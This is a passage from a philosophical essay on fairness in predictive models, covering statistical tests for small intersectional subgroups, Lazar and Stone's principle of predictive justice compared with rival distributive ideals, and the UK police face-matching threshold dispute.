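Even if everyone agrees that a group defined by a combination of attributes counts, it may contain too few people for anyone to check how well a model works for them. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that combines three yes-or-no attributes, such as whether someone is non-white, with three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. This produces 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 subgroups, without including age.

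An audit of 100,000 people would have an average of 39 in each subgroup. If a model were 80% accurate for every subgroup, chance alone would make its measured accuracy about 56% in the lowest-scoring subgroup and 97% in the highest. Real subgroups also differ greatly in size. *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) divided data on reoffending into only 12 combinations of sex and race, and had to omit Native American women because the data contained none.

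One response is to allow larger performance gaps for smaller groups. Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population and requiring the result to stay below a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up 10% of the population can have a gap of up to ten points. A group that makes up less than 1% has no protection, since the model could be wrong about every member and still pass.

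Himmelreich and colleagues object that this violates what they call minimal justice, which requires that no group face a lower standard of fairness, especially a group that already suffers injustice. They present this requirement as weaker than the priority Lazar and Stone defend for disadvantaged groups, because it demands only that these groups get at least as much weight as others. A single standard for everyone would satisfy minimal justice but might not satisfy Lazar and Stone's principle, which can require further improvement for a disadvantaged group that already meets the standard.

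They also argue that the allowance discourages data collection. Suppose a model is 15% accurate for a group and 85% accurate overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007. If researchers collect more records and its share rises to 20%, the weighted gap rises to 0.14, although the model has not become any worse. (Himmelreich and colleagues give the second figure as 0.014, which seems to be a slip.)

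### The optimist's and the pessimist's tests

Himmelreich and colleagues propose two tests of their own, which allow for uncertainty without lowering the standard. Both set a required level of performance, c, that is the same for every group. The optimist presumes that a model meets it until the evidence shows otherwise, and the pessimist presumes the opposite. If m is the model's measured accuracy for a group and n is the number of members tested, the optimist rejects the model when

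m + 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n) < c

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far m is likely to be from the true accuracy by chance. Multiplying it by 1.64 means that a model that only just meets the standard faces rejection about 5% of the time. The pessimist subtracts the same margin instead of adding it, and accepts the model only if the result is above c for every group. With a required accuracy of 0.70, the cut-offs are these:

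| People tested | Optimist rejects if measured accuracy is below | Pessimist accepts only if measured accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.586 | 0.794 |
| 200 | 0.644 | 0.750 |
| 1,000 | 0.676 | 0.723 |

Both tests apply the same standard to every group, so Himmelreich and colleagues conclude that both satisfy minimal justice. But the optimist's test protects small groups much less in practice. Suppose the standard is 70% accuracy and a model's true accuracy for a group is 60%. With 1,000 people, the optimist would almost certainly reject the model. With 50 people, she would reject it only if 29 or fewer predictions were correct, which would happen about 44% of the time.

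The pessimist has the opposite problem. In the COMPAS data, Himmelreich and colleagues' own models were on average 94% accurate for Native American men aged 25 to 45, but there were only six of these men. The pessimist could certify an accuracy of only 79%, while the optimist couldn't rule out 100%. An auditor who required a model to pass the pessimist's test for thousands of subgroups would reject almost any model, however good. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest that the choice between the two approaches should depend on the risks of using the model.

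The formula also fails in the smallest groups. If a group has one member and the model is right about her, then m is 1 and the standard error is zero, so even the pessimist would certify perfect accuracy. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. When any relevant count is below 30, they switch to a method that starts with a wide range of possible rates and narrows it as data come in, so a handful of cases is never treated as certain evidence.

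Testing many groups at once makes a disparity even harder to verify. If a model were exactly at the required standard for all 2,592 subgroups, the optimist's test would raise about 130 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests, would prevent most of these. But it would also lower the cut-off for a group of 50 from 59% to roughly 41%, which is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Himmelreich and colleagues mention this correction but leave overlapping groups for later work.

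They also admit that the optimist's test might reward developers who avoid collecting data, since a model can't fail for a group that nobody has measured. To see whether this happens, they retrained models on 18 public datasets using between 10% and 100% of the records for the group closest to failing. The optimist's measure tended to rise with more data, which suggests that the extra records helped the models more than they exposed problems. This is modest reassurance, because software limitations meant they had to measure accuracy partly on people whose records were used to train the models.

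### What small samples mean for the principle

Neither test directly checks whether a model satisfies Lazar and Stone's principle, because both assess whether performance is good enough rather than whether it could be better. An auditor who has found an alternative model can run both models on the same people and look at the cases where one is right and the other wrong.

Suppose that, among 50 minority women, the alternative model corrects five mistakes and makes two new ones, raising accuracy by six percentage points. If the two models were equally good, luck would produce a result at least this favourable to the alternative 23% of the time. With 1,000 minority women and the same proportions, the alternative would correct 100 mistakes and make 40 new ones, and the probability of a result that favourable arising by luck would be less than one in a million. The improvement may be equally real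 in both cases, but a critic could prove it only in the larger group.

So a model can violate the principle without anyone being able to show it. How much proof is needed depends on what it is for. Five corrections against two new mistakes is weak evidence for accusing a company of injustice, but it is reason enough for a developer choosing between the models to pick the alternative if doing so leaves nobody worse off.

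Statistical tests can miss real gaps in small groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) used artificial data in which a model caught 85% of the people with a feature in a large reference group, but only 70% in several small groups. When a small group had about five people with the feature, the test detected the 15-point gap in 9% of runs. Detection rose to 52% with 30 such people and 95% with 120. Some groups are too small for any gap to be statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues studied differences in how often a model gives people a favourable result. If the model rejects 90% of the population, even a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 members before the difference is statistically significant.

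Ignoring the uncertainty also gives unreliable results. Ferrara and colleagues repeatedly split the COMPAS data at random and applied a common rule that flags any gap of more than ten points. For one small group, the rule flagged a violation in about half of the splits, while their own test consistently found too little evidence. For a large group in US census data, the rule missed a smaller gap that their test detected.

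An audit that finds no disparity is therefore hard to interpret. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, list three possible explanations: there is no disparity, the auditors looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating such groups as unresolved, which seems right for Lazar and Stone's principle too. Auditors can then collect more data or combine similar groups, though combining them may hide the kind of problem the 1,300-person example illustrates.

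Developers can look for other evidence, such as which features a model uses and how it was built. If they trained a speech recogniser on almost no recordings of a certain accent, they have good reason to expect it to work badly for the six people in the audit who speak that way. They may also know how to fix it, which matters most under the principle.

### Can data labels pick out social groups?

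All these tests sort people by labels in a dataset, such as "female" or "Black". In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticise the common practice of drawing causal diagrams in which sex is one factor among many, then asking what difference it makes when other factors stay the same. To measure the direct effect of sex on university admission, for example, researchers might compare women and men who apply to the same department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this misunderstands what sex is, because it isn't separate from the rest of a person's social life and so can't be changed on its own.

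The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with a model that predicts who will be a good programmer. The model has no information about sex, but it learns that people who majored in mathematics tend to do well. If society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, being likely to study mathematics may be part of what it is to be a man in that society, in which case the model isn't really blind to sex. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replies that researchers can still study discrimination causally if they focus on signals of sex or race, such as perhaps the name on an application.

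This criticism is a serious problem for proposals that compare people who are alike in everything except race or sex. It is a much smaller problem for Lazar and Stone's principle, which doesn't require anyone to separate sex from everything that goes with it. An auditor finds out how well a model works for women by testing it on women with the degrees, jobs and incomes they actually have. The principle already treats groups as products of a particular society.

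The auditor still needs to decide who belongs to each group. Suppose a model is 60% accurate for a disadvantaged group and 90% accurate for everyone else, and one in five of the people recorded as members of the disadvantaged group don't belong there. Measured accuracy for the group would be 66%, and the 30-point gap would look like a 24-point gap. This example assumes there is a right answer about who belongs. If race consists partly in how others treat a person, even careful records of ancestry or self-description may leave out part of what determines a person's race.

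The encyclopedia distinguishes a strong and a modest version of the objection. The strong version, that comparisons based on data labels reveal nothing about fairness between real social groups, goes too far because a crude label can still reveal a real problem. Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin shade, and this was enough to expose the gaps in facial recognition because cameras respond to skin shade, even though it is not the same as race.

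On the modest version, anyone who makes such comparisons must state and defend the view of race or sex behind them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves call for this openness. Lazar and Stone's principle requires it anyway, because a critic can't say that a group is systematically disadvantaged without some account of what makes people members of it. For example, an auditor might have both the race defendants report and the race police officers record. If a model works worse for Black defendants only when she uses the officers' labels, she has to argue that being seen as Black by the police is what matters.

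## When a loss to advantaged groups is disproportionate

Lazar's handout *On the Site of Predictive Justice* gives no formula for how large a loss to advantaged groups must be to count as disproportionate. Other ideals of fair distribution, most of which philosophers developed for income or welfare, give more definite answers, and it helps to compare them on a single example.

Suppose a developer can choose among six models for a population of 9,000 advantaged and 1,000 disadvantaged people. All six cost the same to build, and every error does the same harm. The letters here stand for models, not groups.

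| Model | Accuracy for advantaged people | Accuracy for disadvantaged people | Errors about advantaged people | Errors about disadvantaged people | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 450 | 200 | 650 |
| B | 94.5% | 86% | 495 | 140 | 635 |
| C | 92% | 89% | 720 | 110 | 830 |
| D | 85% | 90% | 1,350 | 100 | 1,450 |
| E | 80% | 80% | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| F | 95% | 84% | 450 | 160 | 610 |

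### What the rival ideals recommend

Someone who wants strict equality has to choose Model E, the only one that is equally accurate for both groups. It also makes the most errors. Someone who cares only about the disadvantaged group would choose Model D, which is correct for 90% of that group.

A model is Pareto efficient if no available alternative is better for one group without being worse for the other. Requiring Pareto efficiency rules out Model A, because Model F is four points better for disadvantaged people and just as good for everyone else. It also rules out Model E, which is worse for both groups than B, C or D. But a developer can't use this requirement to choose among the remaining four.

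A developer who wants the fewest errors would choose Model F, which makes 610. She counts every person's error equally, and advantaged people outnumber disadvantaged people nine to one. So half a percentage point of accuracy for advantaged people (45 errors) outweighs four points for disadvantaged people (40 errors).

Maximin is the rule of making the worst-served group as well served as possible. It favours Model C, where the lower of the two groups' accuracies is 89%, over Model D, where the advantaged group has the lower accuracy, at 85%. Maximin does not take into account the size of the losses it imposes. If a seventh model were 89.1% accurate for both groups, maximin would favour it over Model C, even though switching to it would spare one disadvantaged person an error and impose errors on 261 advantaged people.

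Maximin resembles the difference principle that John Rawls defended in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which requires social and economic inequalities to bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls meant the principle for a society's basic institutions and for goods such as income, so it applies to a model's accuracy only by analogy. The analogy supports Model C if the least advantaged are the people a model serves worst. But Rawls identified the least advantaged by their place in society, and Model D is the most accurate for people who are least advantaged in that sense.

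Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* describes a less extreme view, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. To apply this to accuracy, a developer could square each group's error rate before multiplying it by the size of the group. Each additional point of error then counts for more in a group whose error rate is already high. Model B has the lowest total, at 9,000 × 0.055² + 1,000 × 0.14² = 46.8, compared with 48.1 for Model F. A formula that penalised high error rates steeply enough would favour Model C instead. Lazar and Stone also give some people priority, but they do so by social position. Under Model D, a developer who instead gave priority to the people with the worst predictions would start to favour the advantaged group.

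Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is that everyone has enough. If 85% accuracy is enough, Models B, C and D all qualify, and B makes the fewest errors of the three. If the minimum is 84%, Model F also qualifies, and if it is 90%, none of the six models do. Anyone applying this view therefore has to defend a particular minimum. Under this view, disadvantaged people also have no complaint once a model reaches the minimum, even if the developer could serve them better without giving anything up. They would still have a complaint under Lazar and Stone's principle.

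### Equality and levelling down

Suppose the developer already uses Model A and switches to Model E for the sake of equality. The switch adds 1,350 errors about advantaged people and prevents none about disadvantaged people. It is therefore open to what Parfit called the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in at least one respect, even when it benefits nobody, and many people find that hard to believe.

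Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell apply the objection to computer science in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). Researchers there usually define fairness as a small gap between groups, and many of their methods close the gap by making predictions worse for the better-served group, or even for everyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell conclude that researchers rarely report enough about the resulting harms to justify this. They recommend "levelling up", in which developers set a minimum rate of performance that a model must reach for each group. This is closer to Frankfurt's view than to strict equality.

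An egalitarian can reply that she values accuracy as well as equality. She might then prefer Model C, with its three-point gap, to Model E, which has none. This position is reasonable, but she must then say how much accuracy she would give up to narrow the gap by a point. Her view is therefore vague in the same way that critics say "disproportionate" is.

Lazar and Stone's principle avoids the objection because it gives the gap itself no weight. Model E violates the principle because Model F is four points better for disadvantaged people and fifteen points better for advantaged people. The principle never requires levelling down, but it doesn't always forbid it. A model that is 75% accurate for advantaged people and 90% accurate for disadvantaged people would satisfy the principle, because no available model is more accurate for disadvantaged people. Yet it would be ten points worse than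 Model D for advantaged people and no better for anyone. A defender can add Pareto efficiency as a second necessary condition, which would exclude this model without changing the principle.

### The exchange rate

We can compare the remaining models by calculating an exchange rate, which is the number of points advantaged people lose for each point disadvantaged people gain. In the move from Model F to Model B, advantaged people lose half a point and disadvantaged people gain two, a rate of 0.25. From B to C, advantaged people lose 2.5 points and disadvantaged people gain three, a rate of 0.83. From C to D, advantaged people lose seven points and disadvantaged people gain one, a rate of 7.

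Suppose a critic sets the highest exchange rate she would still call proportionate. A model then violates the principle if some alternative would help disadvantaged people at or below that rate.

| Highest proportionate rate | Models that satisfy the principle | The one that costs advantaged people least |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | F, B, C, D | F |
| From 0.25 to just under 0.83 | B, C, D | B |
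| From 0.83 to just under 7 | C, D | C |
| 7 or more | D | D |

Model D appears in every row because the principle permits it at any exchange rate, even though it makes 630 more errors about advantaged people than Model C in order to make ten fewer about disadvantaged people. The principle's wording protects disadvantaged people from neglect but doesn't limit how much advantaged people can be made to sacrifice. It therefore sets only a minimum, and a developer who wants to choose one model needs a further rule. The last column uses a simple rule, choosing the permitted model with the smallest loss to advantaged people. Lazar and Stone's principle doesn't include this rule, but the rule seems a natural addition, since any larger sacrifice would be more than proportionality requires.

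### Points or people?

The move from F to B looks like a bargain in percentage points. In numbers of people it looks much less attractive, because it spares 20 disadvantaged people an error and imposes one on 45 advantaged people. To convert between the two, multiply the exchange rate by the ratio of the groups' sizes, which here is nine:

errors imposed per error spared = exchange rate × (advantaged people ÷ disadvantaged people)

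Moving from F to B therefore imposes 2.25 errors for each one spared, moving from B to C imposes 7.5, and moving from C to D imposes 63. A developer who counted all errors equally would refuse any exchange rate above one ninth, or about 0.11.

If both groups had 5,000 members, moving from F to B would spare 100 people and burden 25. If only 100 people in a population of 10,000 were disadvantaged, the move would spare two and burden about 50, even though the accuracies are the same in both cases. So if we count people, a group's claim gets weaker as the group gets smaller, but if we compare percentage points of accuracy, its size doesn't matter.

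The principle compares a model's performance across groups, which suggests counting percentage points rather than people. This protects small groups, which often get worse predictions because developers have fewer records of them. If their size also weakened their claim to an improvement, it would disadvantage them twice. But each of the 45 people has lost as much as each of the 20 has gained, so someone who favours Model B has to explain why an error about a disadvantaged person should count at least 2.25 times as much as an error about an advantaged person.

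That is plausible, since a poor defendant may be less able than a rich one to challenge a mistaken score, and a group's history of unjust treatment may strengthen its claim. The weight of 7.5 that Model C requires needs a much stronger argument, and hardly anyone would accept the weight of 63 that Model D requires. The move from B to C can be described as an exchange rate of 0.83 or as 7.5 errors for one. The first sounds modest by comparison, so an honest assessment should report both.

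### Is "disproportionate" too vague?

A critic can object that the principle leaves the whole moral question open because it doesn't settle what counts as disproportionate. A developer who thinks any exchange rate above 0.1 is disproportionate may keep Model F, which she would have chosen anyway by counting errors. Another who accepts rates up to 10 must adopt Model D. Both can say they follow the principle. If the highest acceptable rate is zero, the principle requires only those improvements for disadvantaged groups that involve no loss to advantaged groups. If it is very high, the principle requires whatever is best for disadvantaged people, almost regardless of the loss to others. People who disagree about how much priority disadvantaged groups should have will therefore also disagree about which losses are disproportionate.

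The best reply is that a standard can guide people without a formula. The law requires drivers to take reasonable care and lets people defend themselves with proportionate force. Neither standard has a formula, but courts apply both every day, and most cases never reach court because the answer is obvious.

Models A and E violate the principle at every exchange rate, so a company that used Model A could not defend it by appealing to a different exchange rate. If disadvantaged people are to have any priority, the highest proportionate rate in this population must be above 0.11, because at 0.11 everyone's errors count the same. And if a company once accepted a one-point loss for its wealthier customers to gain two points for its poorer ones, it can't easily call a half-point loss for the same gain disproportionate.

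This reply does not settle the choice between Models B and C. Moving from B to C would spare 30 disadvantaged people and burden 225 advantaged people, and people who accept the principle could reasonably disagree about whether that is too much. The answer may also depend on how bad the errors are, since a wrongful arrest is a much larger loss than an irrelevant advertisement. So the objection is partly right. The principle is useful for exposing improvements that developers have neglected, but much less useful for choosing between two fairly good models.

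### Do better predictions for one group usually cost another?

How serious that weakness is depends on how many real models are like Model A and could be improved with little or no loss. One simple reason to expect few is that if a developer has already found the model with the fewest errors, any further requirement can only leave the total number of errors the same or increase it. In the example, every alternative to Model F makes more errors.

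But the argument assumes that she has found Model F. Models A and B are 93.5% and 93.65% accurate overall, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would barely notice a difference, even though B's predictions are correct for 60 more disadvantaged people. The research on model multiplicity discussed earlier gives reason to expect such pairs of models.

In 2021, Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani looked for the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in real programmes. They studied models that helped decide who should get limited help in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. By adjusting the cut-offs for different groups, they made the programmes reach people in need at more equal rates, with a negligible loss of accuracy. This shows that selection can be made fairer with little loss of accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that prediction can be, because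 changing a cut-off doesn't change anyone's score.

Better data can improve the scores themselves. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) argues that enriching the data could promote both fairness and accuracy, whereas many developers pursue fairness by leaving data out. It adds to the evidence that hiding demographic characteristics from an algorithm does little to make it fair. It also cites theoretical work that supports making the most accurate predictions first and accounting for fairness afterwards. That order fits Lazar and Stone's distinction between predictions and decisions, though they would add that "most accurate" doesn't specify for whom the predictions are accurate.

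Easy improvements also run out. When Hays and colleagues repeatedly retrained models on public credit and housing data in 2025, the expected gain from another attempt soon became tiny. A developer who has done the same, and who can't get better data, may well have reached the point where helping one group means hurting another. The evidence so far suggests that many developers have not reached that point, but it doesn't show how many.

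### Face matching on the Police National Database

A dispute in the United Kingdom shows how hard it can be to say what is lost through an improvement and who bears the loss. Police run about 25,000 face-matching searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the software compares it with about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. It gives each comparison a similarity score and can return only the faces that score above a threshold.

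The test appears in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the government published that December. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly between women and men and between Asian, Black and white people. It ran 3,513 searches for people whose photographs were in the database and 3,914 for people whose photographs were not. A search for someone not in the database is a false positive if it returns anyone.

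| Threshold | False positives, Black people | False positives, white people | True matches found, Black people | True matches found, white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 51.0% | 11.6% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 0.75 | 23.7% | 2.4% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| 0.80 | 5.5% | 0.04% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| 0.85 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.9% | 91.3% |

Most of the false positives among Black people at 0.80 involved women. The rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women.

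Whether a stricter threshold reduces inequality depends on how one measures it. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 shrinks the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people from 39 percentage points to about five, but increases the ratio from about four to more than 100. An official who cared only about equal ratios would prefer 0.70, even though it produces far more false positives for both groups. With no threshold at all, every search for someone who isn't in the database returns wrong faces, so both groups have a false positive rate of 100%. This is levelling down in a real system, and it shows why the principle is based on how well a model works for disadvantaged people rather than on the gap between groups.

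#### The dispute over the threshold

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to internal documents, the higher threshold cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. On 25,000 searches a month, that would be a fall from 14,000 to 3,500.

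The council and the Home Office refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office says that at the operational setting, the software found over 99% of true matches in the test. Based on the laboratory's figures, this suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

On the test images, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 looks worthwhile. It would prevent about 49 false positives in every 1,000 searches for Black people who aren't in the database. In every 1,000 searches for people who are in the database, the system would miss 24 more Black people and 18 more white people. Raising the threshold again to 0.90 doesn't look worthwhile, because it would prevent only six more false positives per 1,000 searches for Black people who aren't in the database. The system would miss another 99 Black people and 56 white people per 1,000 searches for people who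 are in it.

The test can't show what the police lost in practice, however. Even at 0.90 the software still found 92% of true matches, so the test doesn't account for a fall of three-quarters in useful leads. Many of the lost leads may have been false, since the real database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test and a stranger in it is more likely to resemble the person in the picture. Another possible explanation is that real pictures are worse. The volunteers' photographs were generally of good quality, and a blurred image from a security camera may give even a true match a low score. The police lost more from the stricter threshold if most of the lost leads were true than if most were false. To settle this, they would have to report how many of those leads had identified the right person.

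In a statement quoted by DESIblitz, the council's lead for the database said the reversal "was made to best protect the public from those who could cause harm". Officers are also supposed to check every potential match before acting. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

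#### Who bears the loss

As the National Physical Laboratory points out, a false positive affects someone in the custody database, not the unknown person in the picture. The person in the database may become a suspect in a crime she had nothing to do with, and she usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the picture. So a stricter threshold mainly protects Black and Asian people whose photographs the police already hold.

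When the software misses a true match, the person missed is often the offender, who has no reason to complain. The loss falls on the victim, on anyone the offender harms later, and sometimes on the family of a missing person the police are trying to identify. These people belong to every group, but if disadvantaged people suffer more crime, as they do in many places, they may bear more than their share of the loss.

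This makes the case awkward for the principle as Lazar and Stone word it. The principle excuses unequal performance only if reducing it would cause a disproportionate decline in performance for advantaged groups. The police can't claim that white people would suffer most, because in the test a stricter threshold reduced true matches slightly more for Black people than for white people. Unsolved crimes count only under the amended principle, as a harm other than lost performance. The case also shows that better performance for a group doesn't necessarily benefit that group. Better recognition of Black faces makes it easier to find Black suspects, and whether Black people as a group gain from that depends on how the police treat them.

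The difference between rates and numbers of people matters here too. The laboratory calculated who would appear as the top false match at a threshold of 0.70 if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. White men would be the largest group, at 29%, because they make up 69% of arrests. Black women would make up 9%, although they account for 1% of arrests. Someone who counted people would therefore worry most about white men, while someone who compared rates would worry most about Black women, because their share of the false matches is about nine times their share of the searches.

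#### Better software

Moving the threshold does not change anyone's similarity score, so on a strict view the dispute is about a decision, not a prediction. The principle applies more directly to the choice of software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's program when version 5.9 was available. Cognitec says that its upgrades improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

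The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) provides stronger evidence. It tested the program the Home Office has chosen as a replacement, using the same volunteers and the same kinds of photographs. Across a range of thresholds, the program found every true match and returned no false positives for any group. Within that range, nobody has to give up accuracy for anyone else. The developer in the example would be in the same position if they had found a seventh model that was 100% accurate for both groups.

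Perfect results can also mean that a test was too easy. When the laboratory set the new program's threshold far above the ideal range, true matches fell to 95.2% for white people, 92.5% for Black people and 90.2% for Black women. Similar differences might appear at ordinary settings when images are poor, since poor images tend to lower the scores of true matches. But even if the new program is somewhat biased in use, the test is good evidence that the old program's errors were avoidable.

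The improvement therefore requires only money and time. The Home Office said in December 2025 that operational testing would begin early in 2026. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, it said that forces could begin to adopt the new program in 2027, more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias. Replacing a national system takes time, and it is reasonable to weigh some delay as a burden under the amended principle. But this doesn't mean the police had to keep the looser threshold while they waited.

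Their defence of that choice relies heavily on officers catching the software's mistakes. A police inspectorate examined this in November 2026, and *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the Guardian's account of its findings. The software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators didn't know that a match was a lead, not evidence, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action.

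When the police chose a threshold, they privately decided how many false suspects to accept for each additional lead. Even the data protection regulator, the ICO, did not learn of the bias until late 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Judging whether a loss is disproportionate requires knowing its size, but the police have published neither the threshold nor the number of correct identifications it preserves.

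## Whether a prediction can be unjust apart from its use

In the dispute over the Police National Database, a software company's program produced the scores and the police chose the threshold. A critic might object to the threshold but not the scores, or to the scores whatever the threshold. Lazar and Stone think both can be moral objections. Their thesis, in Lazar's handout *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, is that the norms of predictive justice are "explanatorily distinct" from the norms governing the decisions that predictions lead to. This means someone can explain why a prediction is unjust without mentioning any unjust decision.

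Suppose a company builds a model to detect skin cancer, and it misses more cancers in darker skin because the company didn't bother to collect enough photographs of it. Doctors who trust the model then leave some of these cancers untreated. On Lazar and Stone's view, the model can be unjust before any doctor relies on it, and the missed treatment is a further injustice. Someone who assesses only decisions would instead say the model is bad because patients went without treatment.

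### What principles of justice apply to

The word "site" comes from an argument about Rawls, who meant his principles to apply to a society's basic institutions. Suppose a surgeon agrees with him that inequalities must benefit the least advantaged, but refuses to work full time unless she earns five times the average wage. If the principle applies only to institutions, she can endorse it and still make that demand.

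The philosopher G. A. Cohen disagreed, arguing in *Where the action is: On the site of distributive justice* (1997) that principles of distributive justice also apply to choices that the law leaves people free to make, which would include the surgeon's. Macleod (2012), in *The Domain of Distributive Justice*, explains Cohen's "site" as the sorts of items to which such principles apply. Lazar and Stone's title echoes Cohen's subtitle, and they ask whether predictions are also among those items.

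Cohen's example gives Lazar and Stone only partial support. According to Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (3)* (2009), his fundamental concern was the pattern of benefits and burdens in society, which he called "the upshot of structure and choices alike". On this view, the surgeon's choice matters because it helps determine who gets what. If predictions matter for the same reason, they matter because of the decisions people make with them. Predictions would then be a site of justice, but the norms for them wouldn't be explanatorily distinct.

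Other philosophers focus on procedures. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that relying on algorithms under structural injustice is procedurally unjust, because algorithms lack a nuanced enough model of which cases are relevantly similar. Lazar and Stone accept that outcomes and procedures can be unjust, so they need to show why predictions need their own standard.

### Three reasons for a separate standard

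The handout gives three reasons, each in a sentence or two. The first concerns circularity, and its premises seem to be these:

1. A judge can justify jailing a defendant by citing a prediction that she will reoffend, but only if the prediction is a good one.
2. If predictions have no standard of their own, a prediction is good only if it leads to good decisions.
3. The judge must therefore show that jailing the defendant is a good decision before he can cite the prediction.
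4. But then the prediction can't help to justify jailing her.

This is a good argument against anyone who assesses predictions only by the decisions that follow. It is less effective against minimalists, who already judge predictions by a separate standard, accuracy. Lazar and Stone need the further premise that accuracy alone is not enough, because a developer must also consider for whom the model is accurate. The previous section's Models A and B make that premise plausible, since they were almost equally accurate overall but differed by six points for disadvantaged people.

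Lazar and Stone's second reason is that people might start building models just to serve political ends. Suppose a developer thinks courts jail too many people. If models are judged only by the results of their use, she has a reason to lower every risk score by a third, and a developer who wants tougher courts has a reason to raise them. Judges who knew about this would stop treating the scores as evidence.

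Someone who cares only about outcomes could reply, probably correctly, that distorted scores usually have bad results in the long run. But that gives the developer no reason to be honest when she is confident that a distortion would do good. Lazar and Stone's principle is also political, since it gives priority to groups that society treats unjustly. But it requires better predictions for those groups, so it doesn't support telling a judge that a dangerous defendant is safe.

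The third reason is democratic, since citizens and their representatives, not engineers, have the authority to decide how to share benefits and burdens. An engineer who adjusts a model to bring about her own idea of a just society takes over part of that decision, and the public may never notice. Narayanan has a similar worry and describes technical work on fairness as "a back door for values". He gives the example of organ transplants. Many people want to save as many lives as possible, but some also think that a patient with a genetic disease deserves a liver more than one who damaged his own. He says that allocation algorithms have favoured saving the most lives, and that this large change in medical ethics seems to have happened with little public debate.

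The democratic argument also applies to engineers who follow Lazar and Stone, because they have to decide which groups are systematically disadvantaged and how much accuracy others may lose. A legislature or regulator could settle both questions in public. That would answer most of the worry, but engineers could then no longer apply the standard by themselves.

Even if all three arguments succeed, they show only that a separate standard would be useful. Accountants, for example, have good reasons to follow rules that don't depend on how investors will use the figures, but a company that breaks such a rule is not necessarily unjust. Lazar and Stone need a different claim to show that violating their standard is unjust, and they argue that models which work badly for disadvantaged groups help to sustain an unjust society.

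### A range of reasonable thresholds

An auditor often needs a threshold to measure a model's performance, but choosing one seems to require a view about the decision. Lazar and Stone propose testing the model over a range of reasonable thresholds. Officials can still choose any threshold within the range.

A threshold reflects a view about how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a wrong flag is w times as bad as a miss. An official should flag someone with probability p of having the feature if the expected harm of not flagging her, p, is greater than the expected harm of flagging her, w(1 − p). This is true when

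p > w/(1 + w)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong flag means jail and is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.8. If a flag leads only to an offer of counselling, a wrong flag might be a quarter as bad as a miss, and the threshold falls to 0.2.

Suppose a developer compares an old model with a new one for a disadvantaged group of 1,000 people, of whom 300 have the feature. Switching to the new model would cost nothing and affect no one else.

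| Threshold | Old model: wrong flags | Old model: missed | New model: wrong flags | New model: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 250 | 30 | 180 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 130 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 230 | 15 | 230 |

Whether a model violates the principle depends on the kind of decision its scores are used for. The new model is better at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 but slightly worse at 0.8. If the county uses the scores to offer counselling, and any threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 is reasonable, the old model violates the principle. But if the county uses them to jail people, and only thresholds near 0.8 are reasonable, the old model is better.

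This reintroduces the decision, but it doesn't make the argument for jailing a particular defendant circular. A judge who uses a threshold of 0.7 can cite a score from a model that performs well everywhere from 0.5 to 0.9 without first showing that 0.7 is right or that this defendant should go to jail. The handout says only that the range "mitigates" the worry about circularity, which seems accurate.

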